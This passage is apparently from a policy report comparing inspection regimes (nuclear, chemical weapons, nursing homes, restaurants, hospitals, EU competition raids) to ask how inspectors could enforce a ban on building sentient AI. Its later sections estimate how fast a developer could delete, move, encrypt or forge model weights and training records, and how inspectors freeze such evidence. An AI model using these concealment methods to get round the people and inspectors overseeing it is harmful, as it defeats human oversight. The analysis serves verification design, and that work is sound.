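Five days is long enough to burn papers or wash a floor, so the convention concentrates on stopping large objects from leaving. Nobody has to watch the exits for up to 24 hours after notice. For up to another 24 hours, the host may record departing vehicles itself or let members of the inspection team do it. After that, the inspectors keep the traffic logs and photograph and film the exits. They can also inspect departing vehicles, within limits the host may set to protect its secrets, and walk the rest of the perimeter under escort to check for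 other exits.

A host therefore has about a day to drive a production vessel off the site, or two days if it falsifies its own log. It can keep cleaning inside for longer, but while the inspectors wait, they can take air, soil and wipe samples in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter, and they might find chemicals that the cleaning washes out.

The inspectors may not search people who leave the site or the private cars they leave in. This limit matters little when the evidence is a chemical reactor, but an employee could carry out a data drive in a coat pocket. Monitoring the gates would also not detect data sent over a network.

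No country appears to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, so the timetable is largely untested. Nobody knows whether a reluctant government would get a team to the correct site perimeter within 36 hours.

### What the host may cover up

Nuclear and chemical inspectors both work under managed access, which lets the host restrict what they see to protect secrets unrelated to the inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, the host may put away sensitive papers, shroud equipment, log off computers and restrict laboratory tests to showing whether particular banned chemicals are present. It must then make every reasonable effort to show that what it has covered has nothing to do with the suspected breach, such as by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

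The host can also ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings instead of visiting them all. If inspectors may enter 10 out of 50 buildings and one contains the evidence, they have a 20% chance of picking that building, or better if they have a good tip. The host can't safely clean just a few buildings, because it doesn't know which ones the inspectors will choose.

The Additional Protocol has similar rules for nuclear sites. A country can ask for managed access for safety or security reasons, to protect commercial secrets, or to avoid spreading information that would help others build weapons. The restrictions must still let the IAEA establish credibly that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Durst and colleagues warn that if an operator conceals too much, the matter could go to the IAEA's Board of Governors. The inspectors would typically return once everyone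 had clarified the rules, but the operator would have had more time in between.

Managed access works when inspectors can test for what is banned without learning confidential information. For example, a chemist can check a drain for nerve agent without finding out how the company makes its new pesticide. The chemical weapons rules allow a site to put away papers and log off computers. If an AI developer did the same, inspectors would see only a room full of identical machines, and they would need a test that worked on the files themselves.

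### Iran's 24 days

The nuclear deal that Iran reached with six world powers in 2015 allowed an even longer delay. It gave inspectors regular access to Iran's declared nuclear facilities and set a separate procedure for suspicious sites that Iran hadn't declared. The IAEA first had to explain its concerns and ask Iran for clarification. If the answer didn't satisfy the agency, it could request access, and the two sides had 14 days to agree on a solution. If they failed, a commission of the deal's parties had seven days to decide what Iran should do, and Iran had three days to do it. The process could therefore take up to 24 days from the request for access, not counting the earlier exchange.

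Critics of the deal said Iran could clean up a site in that time. Defenders replied that uranium is very hard to remove completely. According to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2016), melting uranium to cast a weapon part contaminates crucibles, moulds, tools and the oil in the vacuum pumps. Thin films of uranium inside the furnace are also likely to burn and flake off as very fine particles, which are a further source of contamination. A crew could truck the furnace away in a night, but it would also have to find and remove the dust.

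Some evidence supports the defenders' view. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* reports that the IAEA found uranium particles at two sites that Iran had not declared, and that Iran refused to cooperate with the investigation. Iran had a strong reason to remove the particles before inspectors sampled the sites, but either didn't try hard enough or couldn't. If a clean-up elsewhere had succeeded completely, nobody outside Iran would have heard of it, so these two cases can't show how often cleaning works. The particles also show only that uranium was once there, so the IAEA needed answers from Iran to learn who brought it and why.

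The defenders' argument covers only work that uses nuclear material. Designing a bomb also involves computer simulations and tests of ordinary explosives, and a team could do some of this work without any uranium in the building. Twenty-four days would be more than enough to empty an office and wipe its computers. Simulation leaves no uranium dust for inspectors to find, and it is the part of a weapons programme that most resembles an AI developer's work.

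### The car park in Baghdad

Inspectors can arrive before evidence has left a site and still fail to stop its removal. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq much stronger powers than the IAEA has under ordinary safeguards, including the right to search undeclared sites without notice. Yet in June 1991, Iraqi personnel fired warning shots into the air when inspectors tried to intercept vehicles carrying uranium-enrichment equipment away from a site.

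In September 1991 a team led by Kay searched buildings in Baghdad without warning and found many documents about Iraq's efforts to build a nuclear weapon. Iraqi officials confiscated some of them. The inspectors refused to give up a second set, and Iraqi guards kept the team in a car park for four days. Iraq let them leave with the documents after the Security Council threatened to act.

Because the inspection was a surprise, the papers were still there when the inspectors arrived. Iraq could have moved them had it known a day earlier. But until the inspectors got the papers out, Iraq could still take them back, as it did with the first set. The inspectors kept the second set because they refused to hand it over and the Security Council threatened Iraq. Few inspectors have the Security Council's backing, but HFEA inspectors at least have the support of national law and, with a warrant, the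 police.

### Seals and cameras between visits

Short notice matters less if inspectors have a reliable record of what happened before they arrived. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge, meaning an unbroken assurance that nothing has changed since the last visit.

Suppose inspectors weigh a cylinder of uranium and measure its enrichment, then seal the valve at one end and the drain plug at the other. If both seals are intact at the next visit, the inspectors don't have to measure the contents again. The seals don't stop anybody from opening the cylinder, but they show if somebody has. The IAEA also replaces some seals at random to check for tampering.

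Continuity of knowledge is easy to lose. If a worker accidentally knocks a seal off a cylinder, the IAEA can no longer be sure of the cylinder's contents. Durst and colleagues recommend protective covers and warning signs, and note that plants teach their staff to recognise the seals. Seals also make a lot of work for inspectors. At an enrichment plant's annual stocktake, inspectors replace hundreds of them, and a large plant can keep ten inspectors busy for five working days.

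Cameras can monitor things that seals can't, such as movement through a storeroom. The IAEA can also receive encrypted, authenticated data remotely from some of its equipment. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) notes that virtually all IAEA cameras are in parts of plants that are normally empty. Almost any movement there is worth checking, whereas a camera in a busy workshop would record thousands of innocent movements. Operators and governments generally don't allow cameras in cascade halls, which is one reason the IAEA needs surprise visits there.

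Enrichment plants also use what inspectors call a mailbox. The operator regularly declares its recent cylinder movements in it, before knowing whether inspectors are coming. When inspectors arrive at short notice, they compare the declaration with the cylinders. Like a clinic that has sent its documents to the HFEA, the operator can't change its account to suit the visit. According to PNNL, mailboxes and short-notice inspections reduce the risk that a plant secretly produces extra uranium but are "no substitute for continuous surveillance".

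According to Iran Watch, Iran began denying the IAEA access in February 2021 to surveillance data recorded at the plants that make its centrifuges. In June 2022 it made the IAEA remove its monitoring equipment from those plants and from facilities that enrich uranium or produce uranium concentrate. A few cameras returned to the centrifuge plants in May 2023, but the IAEA still couldn't see the recordings.

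The IAEA thus lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants and count the machines installed there, and seven months after the cameras came down they found the altered pipes at Fordow. But they could not learn from surprise visits there how many centrifuges Iran had built and stored elsewhere. Even if Iran had reinstalled every camera in 2023, the IAEA would have had to reconstruct the second half of 2022 from Iran's own records.

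### Access in Iran since June 2025

The IAEA lost much more after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. IAEA (2025) reported that by early September it had received no accounts of nuclear material from any Iranian facility under safeguards since the attacks, and its inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant, in late August. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025) quotes the IAEA as having "lost continuity of knowledge" of Iran's current stocks of enriched uranium. The institute thinks Iran, fearing an attack, probably moved some of its highly enriched uranium into tunnels at Esfahan.

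Access improved slightly and then worsened. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says its unable to verify* reported that by early 2026 Iran had let inspectors into each undamaged facility at least once since the attacks, except for a power plant under construction. But Iran had also told the IAEA in a letter that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of threats and attacks. Later in the year, The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* reported that the head of the IAEA believed an interim agreement with the United States required Iran to admit inspectors. Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal.

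Iran's bombed sites were still closed to inspectors in November 2026. The IAEA had not entered them since the attacks and had inspected only Bushehr in the previous quarter, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran had not explained what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to a visit. Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster. In early December Iran's nuclear chief said there were no IAEA inspectors in the country, Press TV reported in *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026).

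Returning inspectors could no longer rely on old seals and measurements for uranium that Iran had moved or the bombing had buried, so they would have to find it and measure it again. If some were missing, they might not be able to tell whether it was under rubble, in a tunnel or at an undeclared plant. The uranium would still exist somewhere, but if a country had kept inspectors away from an AI developer for 18 months, the models and logs from that period might not exist.

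The notice rules did not prevent this. A two-hour limit helps only as long as the host lets inspectors in, and the IAEA has no police to force entry. An inspectorate for sentient AI that worked under national law could get a warrant, but an international one would depend on governments, as the IAEA does.

The treaties specify notice periods but not concealment times, so the last column of the table gives rough estimates.

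| Regime | Notice before access | Main evidence | Concealment time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard nuclear safeguards | A week for most routine inspections, 24 hours for more sensitive material, none for some random visits | Measured stocks of nuclear material, compared with the books | Minutes for a false entry; for missing material, as long as it takes to find a replacement |
| Unannounced access to a cascade hall | Up to two hours | Layout of the pipes; uranium particles | Probably days for the pipes, longer for the particles |
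| Additional Protocol | 24 hours, or two hours if inspectors are already on the site | Contents of buildings; environmental samples | Hours or days for equipment, possibly years for particles |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Up to 120 hours, with exit monitoring from at most 48 hours | Production equipment; chemical residues | Minutes for papers, a day or more for large equipment, longer for some residues |
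| Iran nuclear deal, undeclared sites | Up to 24 days from the request for access | Uranium particles | Days for equipment or computers, possibly years for particles |
| UN inspections in Iraq, 1991 | None for some searches | Documents; enrichment equipment | Hours for documents, a day or more for heavy equipment |

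## Whether surprise changes what inspectors find

Clinics and laboratories can often guess roughly when an unannounced visit is due, so regulators must decide how predictable to make their visits as well as how much notice to give. Economists have worked out when random timing should help, and several studies have measured what happens when businesses and hospitals expect an inspection.

### Random visits and regular reviews

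A regulator may inspect a firm both to give it a reason to behave well all the time and to learn how it is doing. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) showed in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* that the first aim favours random visits and the second favours visits at regular intervals.

In their model, a firm's quality is either high or low. Effort makes high quality more likely but costs money. Customers can't see quality directly, so the firm's earnings depend on its reputation, which each inspection corrects by revealing the firm's true quality. Effort today raises earnings only if its effect lasts until the next inspection, so the firm has less reason to make an effort when that inspection is further away. The firm makes a full effort only if, at every moment, the average value of exp(−sT) is at least q. Here T is the time until the next inspection, s combines the interest rate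 with the speed at which quality changes, and q is higher when effort costs more.

Suppose s is 1 per year and q is 0.5. If inspections are regular, the firm is most tempted to slack just after one, when the next is furthest away. To keep it working even then, the regulator must inspect at least every 0.69 years, or 1.44 times a year. For the rest of the cycle the firm has more incentive than it needs, so some of the regulator's money is wasted. If inspections come at random at a constant rate, the firm never has a safe period, and an average of one inspection a year is enough, which is 31% fewer.

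Regular reviews are better for gathering information, because a random visit could come a week after the last inspection, when the regulator already knows the firm's quality and would learn little. When both aims matter, the best policy can be a mixture. Each firm gets a period without inspections, which Varas and colleagues call a "holiday". When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms at once and puts the rest in a pool, from which it picks at random. In the example above, after a three-month holiday, it would inspect 28% of firms immediately and the others at random, at a rate of one visit a year. This takes about 4% more visits than purely random timing, but none of them comes too soon to be useful.

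The best timing also depends on what the inspected party is supposed to be doing. For example, if an engineer responsible for a plant's safety neglects the job, there might be a 50% chance each month of an accident that would end the job anyway. An inspector can punish the neglect only by arriving before the accident. A visit fixed for the end of the second month would have a 25% chance of arriving in time. A visit at the end of either the first or the third month, with equal chances, would have a 31% chance (half of 50% plus half of 12.5%). The average wait is the same, but the random visit deters neglect more. However, an engineer who wasn't visited at the end of the first month would know that no inspector was coming for two more months. A constant risk of inspection would prevent the engineer from knowing this.

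Predictable inspections work better when a researcher is working towards a discovery that would end the project and make further inspections unnecessary. If an honest researcher has a 50% chance of success each month, the inspector will have to make a visit planned for the end of the second month only 25% of the time, compared with 31% under the random plan. A researcher who slacks never makes the discovery and will still be there whenever the inspector comes, so random timing makes visits to honest researchers more likely without adding much of a threat to those who slack.

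A ban on creating sentient AI resembles the engineer's job because the developer has to prevent something every day and is never finished. However, the engineer's accident is public, whereas a developer that secretly built a forbidden model might never cause an event that outsiders noticed. Without the risk of a public event, the engineer example gives no reason to prefer random visits.

A better reason for surprise is that a developer with notice could clean up. In theory, random visits again work best when people can remove the signs of past misbehaviour by behaving well just before an inspection. A developer that can delete a model within minutes is an extreme case of this.

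The regulator would also want information for its own sake, because a sentient system would matter even if nobody could punish its maker. In the model of Varas and colleagues, wanting information for its own sake would favour regular reviews. But they assume that an inspection always reveals the firm's true quality, and a scheduled visit would reveal little about a developer that had cleaned up first. A period without inspections after each visit would also be risky, since a developer could use it to train a forbidden model, test it and delete it.

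### Nursing homes between inspections

Inspections of American nursing homes are unannounced but easy to predict. Government rules require one at least every 15 months and about once a year on average, and 74% take place between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. A home is therefore unlikely to be inspected in the first eight months after an inspection, much like a British fertility clinic in the first year of its two-year cycle.

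In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026) used daily payroll records from 2017 to 2019 to see what the homes did between inspections. They combined several measures of staffing with measures of care into a single index of effort. The care measures included how many patients received antipsychotic drugs, which some homes use to keep patients quiet.

Effort stayed fairly high for about 20 weeks after an inspection, when inspectors might return to check that the home had fixed its faults. It was low in the middle of the cycle, when patients were more likely to die, and rose again as the next inspection approached. When effort was one standard deviation higher, mortality was 5.4% lower.

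Gandhi and colleagues found that patients' expected survival, based on their health before admission, barely changed over the inspection cycle, so it is unlikely that these patterns arose because homes admitted sicker patients at certain times. They also found that homes in states with shorter gaps between inspections raised their effort sooner, which suggests that the homes were responding to when they expected the next inspection.

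The researchers then built a model of how homes choose their effort and used it to simulate other timetables with the same number of inspections.

| Timing of inspections | Lives saved per year, compared with no inspections |
|---|---|
| Fixed dates | 771 |
| Current timing | 886 |
| Completely unpredictable | 978 |

Unpredictable timing saves 92 more lives a year than the current system, about as many as 10% more inspections would save. "Predictability turns inspections into a countdown," Shi said in a summary published by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). Unpredictable timing works better because homes respond strongly to a small risk of inspection but raise their effort less and less as the risk grows, so a modest risk all year produces more total effort than a high risk for a few months.

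Unpredictable timing would leave some homes without an inspection for a long time, so the regulator would know slightly less about them. On a scale where 100% means knowing a home's current quality exactly, the regulator's average knowledge would fall from 56.3% to 54.8%. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that raising the number of inspections would save 50% more lives if their timing were unpredictable than if it stayed as it is.

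The estimates for unpredictable and fixed dates come from a simulation, and real homes might respond differently if a regulator changed its timetable. The evidence that homes slacken and then prepare is stronger, since it comes from payrolls and death records. According to the model, the effort a home builds up by the end of a cycle makes inspectors about 19% less likely to cite it for a typical fault, so inspectors who arrive without warning still tend to see homes near their best.

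### Restaurants that know an inspector is in the building

Restaurant inspections provide more direct evidence about what inspectors miss. Casinos and shopping malls in Las Vegas often contain several restaurants, and an inspector may check many of them in one visit. The first restaurant has almost no warning, but the others may hear that the inspector has arrived.

Makofske (2020), in *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, used data from 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants to compare each restaurant's results on days when it was inspected first with its results on other days. When restaurants were inspected first, inspectors gave them 21% more penalty points and found 31% more critical violations, the ones most directly linked to food poisoning. Further tests suggested that the difference wasn't simply due to inspectors getting tired as the day went on.

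The difference was mostly in violations that staff could fix quickly. Makofske found no significant difference in how often inspectors detected more serious hazards that would close a restaurant on the spot, although these were rare. Restaurants can't fix many of these hazards even with a few hours' notice. This fits the comparison between notice period and concealment time, since a brief warning helped restaurants hide the faults they could fix in time, but probably not the others.

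In May 2020, because of the pandemic, Maricopa County, Arizona, replaced surprise visits with video inspections at places that served food to vulnerable people, such as hospitals and nursing homes. Inspectors had to book the video inspections in advance. They continued to visit most other food businesses in person.

A video inspection might miss a dirty floor because nobody pointed the camera at it. To separate the camera's limits from the effect of advance notice, Makofske (2024), in *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence*, first looked at five rules that inspectors check with a test, such as a thermometer reading that staff must show them, in both video and in-person inspections. He compared 619 establishments that switched to video with 13,660 that did not. Inspectors found 53% fewer violations of the five rules by video, and the drop disappeared when surprise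 visits returned.

The kitchens also seem to have become more careless between appointments. When inspectors returned without warning, they found 25% more violations of all kinds than before the switch. Appointments therefore gave staff time to hide problems and less reason to avoid them. If AI inspectors made appointments, a developer would likewise have less reason to obey the ban between inspections.

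Measuring equipment can be predictable too. Some American air-pollution monitors run only every sixth day. Makofske describes a 2021 study by the economist Zou, who used satellite data to measure pollution near these monitors and found it 1.6% lower on the days they ran. Zou also found that local governments were more likely to issue air-quality warnings on those days. The effect is small, perhaps because cutting a city's pollution is harder than cleaning a kitchen.

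### Why a Danish trial found no difference

The most rigorous direct comparison of announced and unannounced inspections, a randomised trial in Denmark, found almost no difference. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, recruited 23 of the country's 30 public hospitals. They gave each hospital the date of a meeting with its managers and let it assume that inspectors would begin work two days before the meeting. The inspectors did so at 11 hospitals and arrived about three months early at the other 12.

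In each team, a doctor and a nurse checked the hospital against up to 113 indicators of good practice. Hospitals fell short on 4.0% of checks in the unannounced inspections and 3.5% in the announced ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 0.6 percentage points, which could easily have arisen by chance (P = 0.54).

The hospitals had little at stake because Ehlers and colleagues had agreed not to publish the results or use them to decide on accreditation, the official recognition that a hospital meets required standards. Hospitals that thought they knew the date therefore had no formal reason to prepare. The researchers acknowledge that managers may have chosen not to, especially as many Danish doctors already considered accreditation a waste of time.

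The trial also can't rule out a proportional effect as large as the one in Las Vegas. A 31% increase in faults found would have raised the rate from 3.5% to about 4.6%. That 1.1-point difference is well within the trial's 95% confidence interval, which runs from 2.5 percentage points more faults in unannounced inspections to 1.3 points fewer. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a much larger effect, a rise from 5% to 10%, and their results do count against an effect of that size.

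Ehlers and colleagues mention an earlier pilot study in two Australian accreditation programmes, which suggested that more organisations would fail if inspectors gave only short notice. Australia ran another trial in 2017 and then made short-notice inspections compulsory for all its hospitals, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*. The same paper points out that the Danish trial didn't examine whether unannounced inspections improve a hospital's safety culture, which they might do even if inspectors found no more faults on the day.

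### When inspectors are in the hospital

American hospitals have more to lose, because one that does badly in an inspection can lose its accreditation or even close. Inspectors from the Joint Commission, which accredits them, arrive without warning every 18 to 36 months. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during an inspection week with patients admitted in the three weeks before or after. It covered older and disabled patients on Medicare, the government health insurance programme, at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012.

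Of the patients admitted during an inspection week, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in other weeks. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the researchers estimated a fall of 0.12 percentage points. If the inspections caused it, they prevented roughly 290 deaths among the 244,787 patients admitted in those weeks. To check whether the fall was a coincidence, the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with randomly chosen inspection dates. The real fall was larger than 99.5% of the resulting changes. Mortality fell more in major teaching hospitals, by 0.38 points.

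The study can't show whether inspectors find more when they arrive unannounced, because all of the inspections were unannounced. It does suggest that staff change their behaviour once inspectors arrive. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny*, a Harvard Medical School article, that the effect faded soon after the inspectors left. The researchers found no clear improvement in things that inspectors concentrate on, such as infections caught in hospital, and suspected that doctors and nurses had simply become more vigilant.

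If staff are more careful while inspectors are present, even inspectors who arrive without warning don't see a completely normal week. The same might happen at an AI developer, where engineers could put off a questionable experiment until the inspectors had gone. But being careful that week wouldn't change the logs of a training run that ended a month earlier, unless someone altered them.

The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. The Danish and restaurant studies counted what inspectors found, while the nursing home and American hospital studies measured how staff behaved and how patients fared. Incentives also differed, since the Danish hospitals had little to gain by preparing, whereas the restaurants risked a bad grade and could fix many problems quickly.

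A developer that had built a forbidden model would be more like the restaurants. It would have even more to lose, and it could delete the model faster than a kitchen could clean its refrigerators. But none of these studies involved digital evidence, and most of the faults probably came from carelessness or saving money. People who are deliberately hiding something might prepare for a visit even without knowing when it will come.

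### The chance that a visit comes in time

Surprise is no use if inspectors come only after the evidence has gone. Suppose a developer breaks the ban and the violation is visible for d days, while inspectors visit at random r times a year on average. The chance of a visit on any particular day is about r/365, so the chance of no visit that day is about 1 − r/365. Multiplying this by itself d times gives approximately exp(−rd/365) as the chance of no visit at all. The chance of at least one visit in time is therefore:

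1 − exp(−rd/365)

If inspectors make two visits a year and a violation is visible for 60 days, they have a 28% chance of discovering it. They would have to make about 14 visits a year to raise that chance to 90%. But if intact records of the violation survived for a further 365 days, inspectors would have 425 days to discover it, and two visits a year would be enough for a 90% chance.

| Average visits per year | Visible for 7 days | Visible for 60 days | Visible for 60 days, then in records for 365 |
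|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 15% | 69% |
| 2 | 4% | 28% | 90% |
| 4 | 7% | 48% | 99% |
| 14 | 24% | 90% | Over 99% |

A developer that had broken the ban would be unlikely to keep such records voluntarily, so the last column applies only if the law requires the developer to keep them and the developer complies.

The formula assumes that visits are random. If inspectors came exactly every six months, they would have a 33% chance of catching a 60-day violation that began on an arbitrary date. This is slightly better than the 28% chance with random visits, because those sometimes bunch together. But a developer that knew the dates could start just after one visit and finish before the next, which would reduce the chance to zero.

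The formula also assumes that inspectors who arrive in time always detect the violation. If they have only a 50% chance of detecting it on each visit, two visits a year are only as effective as one perfect visit, and the 90% in the table falls to 69%. The lower figure still assumes that each visit gives inspectors an independent chance of detecting the violation. If they missed it because someone had falsified the records, they would probably miss it again.

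Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, analysed inspections in which inspectors can make mistakes and operators plan around them. In their model, an inspector makes one visit during a fixed period, and a perfect inspection takes place at the end. The operator decides when to start breaking the rules and wants to continue for as long as possible before being detected. Both sides do best by choosing their times at random. If the inspector always came in June, the operator would wait until July to start breaking the rules.

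Suppose the period is a year. If the inspector's visit always detects a violation that has already begun, the violation goes undetected for 134 days on average. If the visit misses half of violations and almost never raises a false alarm, Rothenstein and Zamir's formulas give an average of 221 days. Random timing helps the inspector in both cases, but it doesn't compensate for a poor test.

The assumption most likely to fail at an AI developer is that nobody conceals anything. If an engineer can delete a model before inspectors get from reception to the computers, the inspectors won't find it however often they come. More frequent visits would help only with evidence that takes longer to remove or that the engineer can't access.

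A regulator that couldn't afford 14 visits a year might rely on large fines instead. A developer that cared only about money would obey the ban if the fine, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, was greater than what it stood to gain. The fine would have to be at least 3.6 times the gain if the chance of getting caught was 28%, but only about 1.1 times the gain if the chance was 90%.

However, a larger fine also gives the developer more reason to hide the violation. In *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections*, Dechenaux and Samuel (2016) modelled a firm that can spend money to avoid detection. They found that the regulator should set the highest possible fine if its inspections are unannounced, but that a lower fine may be better if it announces them. A law that combined very large fines with announced inspections might therefore lead developers to spend more on hiding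 violations.

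## How fast digital evidence can vanish and how inspectors freeze it

How quickly a developer could get rid of digital evidence depends on the size of the files, the speed of the network, and whether staff delete the files or move them. Competition authorities have dealt with disappearing files for years, because companies that fix prices often leave the evidence in emails and chat messages. Their inspectors arrive unannounced and, before they start to read the data, try to freeze it so that no one can change or delete it.

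### Moving a trillion-parameter model

Developers commonly store each parameter of a model in two bytes, so a model with a trillion parameters, nearly all of them weights, fills 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A 100-gigabit link carries 100 billion bits a second, so it can send the whole model to another building in 160 seconds.

A full checkpoint is larger because it also holds the data needed to resume training. *TierCheck* (2026), a paper on faster ways of saving checkpoints, gives a size of 14 bytes per parameter. Two bytes store the weight itself, and the other 12 store a more precise copy of it and two running statistics used to calculate how far to adjust it. For a trillion parameters this comes to 14 terabytes, which the same link can carry in just under 19 minutes. Somebody copying the model to continue training it would take the full checkpoint, but they would need only the weights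 to run it elsewhere.

The table shows how much data the link could carry during different notice periods. It also includes the forty minutes that unannounced inspectors might take to get from reception to the right computer.

| Notice period | Data moved | Copies of the weights | Full checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 30 terabytes | 15 | 2 |
| 2 hours | 90 terabytes | 45 | 6 |
| 24 hours | 1,080 terabytes | 540 | 77 |
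| 2 weeks | 15,120 terabytes | 7,560 | 1,080 |

The shortest notice period in nuclear inspections is two hours, which is too little time to restore the pipes in an enrichment plant. In those two hours, an AI developer could move this model's weights 45 times.

A large developer may have much faster connections. The chips described in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) each have a nominal network speed of 100 gigabytes a second, eight times that of the link in the example. But that network connects groups of chips, and the line out of the building may be slower. The paper also tests a model with 2 trillion parameters, which would take twice as long to move as the one in the example.

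Sending the weights over a one-gigabit office line would take nearly four and a half hours, and sending a full checkpoint would take 31 hours. A regulator could slow such transfers by limiting the speed of connections out of a data centre. But an employee could copy the weights to a portable drive in about 33 minutes at one gigabyte a second, and a slow connection wouldn't delay a deletion.

### What survives when a file disappears

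When someone deletes a file, the computer usually just removes it from an index and marks the space as free, so deleting a large checkpoint can be almost as quick as deleting a short letter. The contents may stay on the drive until new data replace them, and other copies may survive in backups or in the older versions that many storage services keep.

Overwriting a file replaces its contents, so it takes longer than deleting it. A computer writing at the speed of the 100-gigabit link would need 19 minutes to overwrite the full checkpoint, though many drives working at once could finish sooner. That copy is then gone for good, but backups and copies on other machines remain, and a log of the overwriting may too. Thorough erasure is also an ordinary security practice, so finding erasure software at an AI developer would prove little. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory note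 on Commission inspections* (2021), the Commission's competition inspectors wipe their storage equipment at the end of a visit so that nobody can reconstruct the company's data "by any known technique".

Destroying an encryption key can be the fastest way to make digital evidence unreadable. Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it, and a typical key is only 32 bytes long. Without it, a 14-terabyte checkpoint becomes unreadable at once, along with any backup that used the same key. Inspectors may still learn from the sizes and dates of the scrambled files, since a 14-terabyte file saved at the end of a long training run is probably a checkpoint. Another copy of the key may also exist, and some cloud services wait several days before destroying a key in case the customer has made a mistake.

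Moving a file abroad leaves it intact but may put it beyond the inspectors' legal reach. The move achieves nothing unless staff also delete the original, which may then be recoverable like any other deleted file. Network records may also show that 14 terabytes were sent out of the building that morning, and whoever received the file knows about it.

If the developer rents its storage, the cloud provider's records survive all four methods. The provider charges for space, so it would know that a customer's files shrank by 14 terabytes at 9:40 on the day of a visit. It might also know which account gave the command, but it wouldn't necessarily know what the files contained.

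### Why forging a history is harder than deleting one

An engineer who deletes a checkpoint leaves a gap that inspectors may ask about. To avoid leaving a gap, the engineer would have to replace the checkpoint with something innocuous.

Suppose a developer used 1,000 chips for three weeks, about 500,000 chip-hours, to train a forbidden model. It then deletes the model and tells inspectors the chips were training a translation system. The inspectors test this claim by re-running part of the training from one of the translation system's checkpoints. The developer could write a false log in an afternoon, but the surest way to produce checkpoints that pass this test would be to train the translation system. That would take a lot more computing, which the developer would also have to explain.

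A forger, unlike someone who only deletes a file, must also make the false history agree with dated records that other people hold. These include the electricity bill, the cloud provider's invoice, the engineers' messages and the supplier's delivery notes. Five sets of records can be compared in 10 pairs and ten sets in 45, and the forger has to get every pair right.

Forgery is easier if the developer controls all the records and has time to prepare. A language model can quickly write months' worth of plausible office messages, and a developer that planned its violation from the start could keep false records as it went along. Inspectors therefore need at least some records that the developer can't alter, or can't alter without leaving traces.

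A gap in the records also proves less than the missing file would have. Unless the law required the developer to keep old checkpoints, the developer could say that it deleted them to free storage space.

### An unannounced competition inspection

In the European Union (EU), the Commission and national authorities both inspect companies they suspect of breaking competition law, and their visits follow a similar sequence. Konkurrence- og Forbrugerstyrelsen's *Afgørelse om Jobteam A/S’ obstruktion af kontrolundersøgelse* (2026), a decision by Denmark's competition authority, provides an unusually exact record of what can go wrong in the first hour. It concerns a visit on 23 April 2024 to JobTeam, a staffing agency in Esbjerg whose franchise arrangements the authority suspected of restricting competition.

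| Time | What happened at JobTeam |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The inspectors began their visit |
| 09:05 | They served a court order on the company's representative |
| 09:25 | The representative, who had left the room to inform colleagues, came back |
| 09:29 | A colleague began deleting emails |
| 09:31 | The email system recorded 200 deletions in a single second |
| 10:01 | The main series of deletions ended |
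| 10:30 | JobTeam's lawyer told the inspectors about the deletions |
| 12:00 the next day | The inspectors finished securing the email data |

A Commission visit also starts with paperwork. The inspectors prove their identity and hand over a certified copy of the decision that orders the inspection. The company signs only to confirm receipt. It may call a lawyer, but the inspectors can enter and occupy offices without waiting for one. They accept only a short delay before examining records.

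Once the company has the decision, it must take "all appropriate measures" to preserve evidence and tell its staff to do the same. This duty continues after the inspectors leave. But telling staff to keep their emails also alerts them, at least indirectly, that something is happening. At JobTeam, the deletions started four minutes after the representative reported having informed colleagues.

Inspectors can close this gap by taking control of the accounts before news of the inspection spreads. The Commission's note allows them to require the company to block individual users' accounts, disconnect running computers from the network and help with administrator access, which gives control over a whole system instead of one person's files. They can also require a litigation hold, a setting that keeps copies of files even if users delete them. At JobTeam, blocking the right account at 09:25 would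 have prevented all the deletions.

The company's technicians often carry out these steps, since they know the system and have the passwords. Inspectors can ask for log files afterwards to check that the technicians followed instructions, but an administrator would still have a chance to sabotage the freeze before that check.

### What the JobTeam log recorded

The employee at JobTeam deleted most of the emails twice, first by moving them to the deleted items folder and then by deleting them from that folder. The email system, Microsoft 365, recorded 5,142 deletion events in 32 minutes. Many of these events involved the same emails at different stages, so the number of separate items was about 3,200.

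The log recorded 44 details for each event, including the time, the user, the name of the item and where it had been. By default, Microsoft 365 keeps emails for 14 days after a user removes them from the deleted items folder, unless the user also removes them from the recovery area. This let the authority restore the deleted emails, and it used several as evidence in its main case.

The employee's hurried deletions also helped the inspectors see which emails mattered. Many of the deleted emails were correspondence with a person who had contacted the authority about JobTeam that year. Another 36 were to a second person who had done so, and 643 were to a former franchisee.

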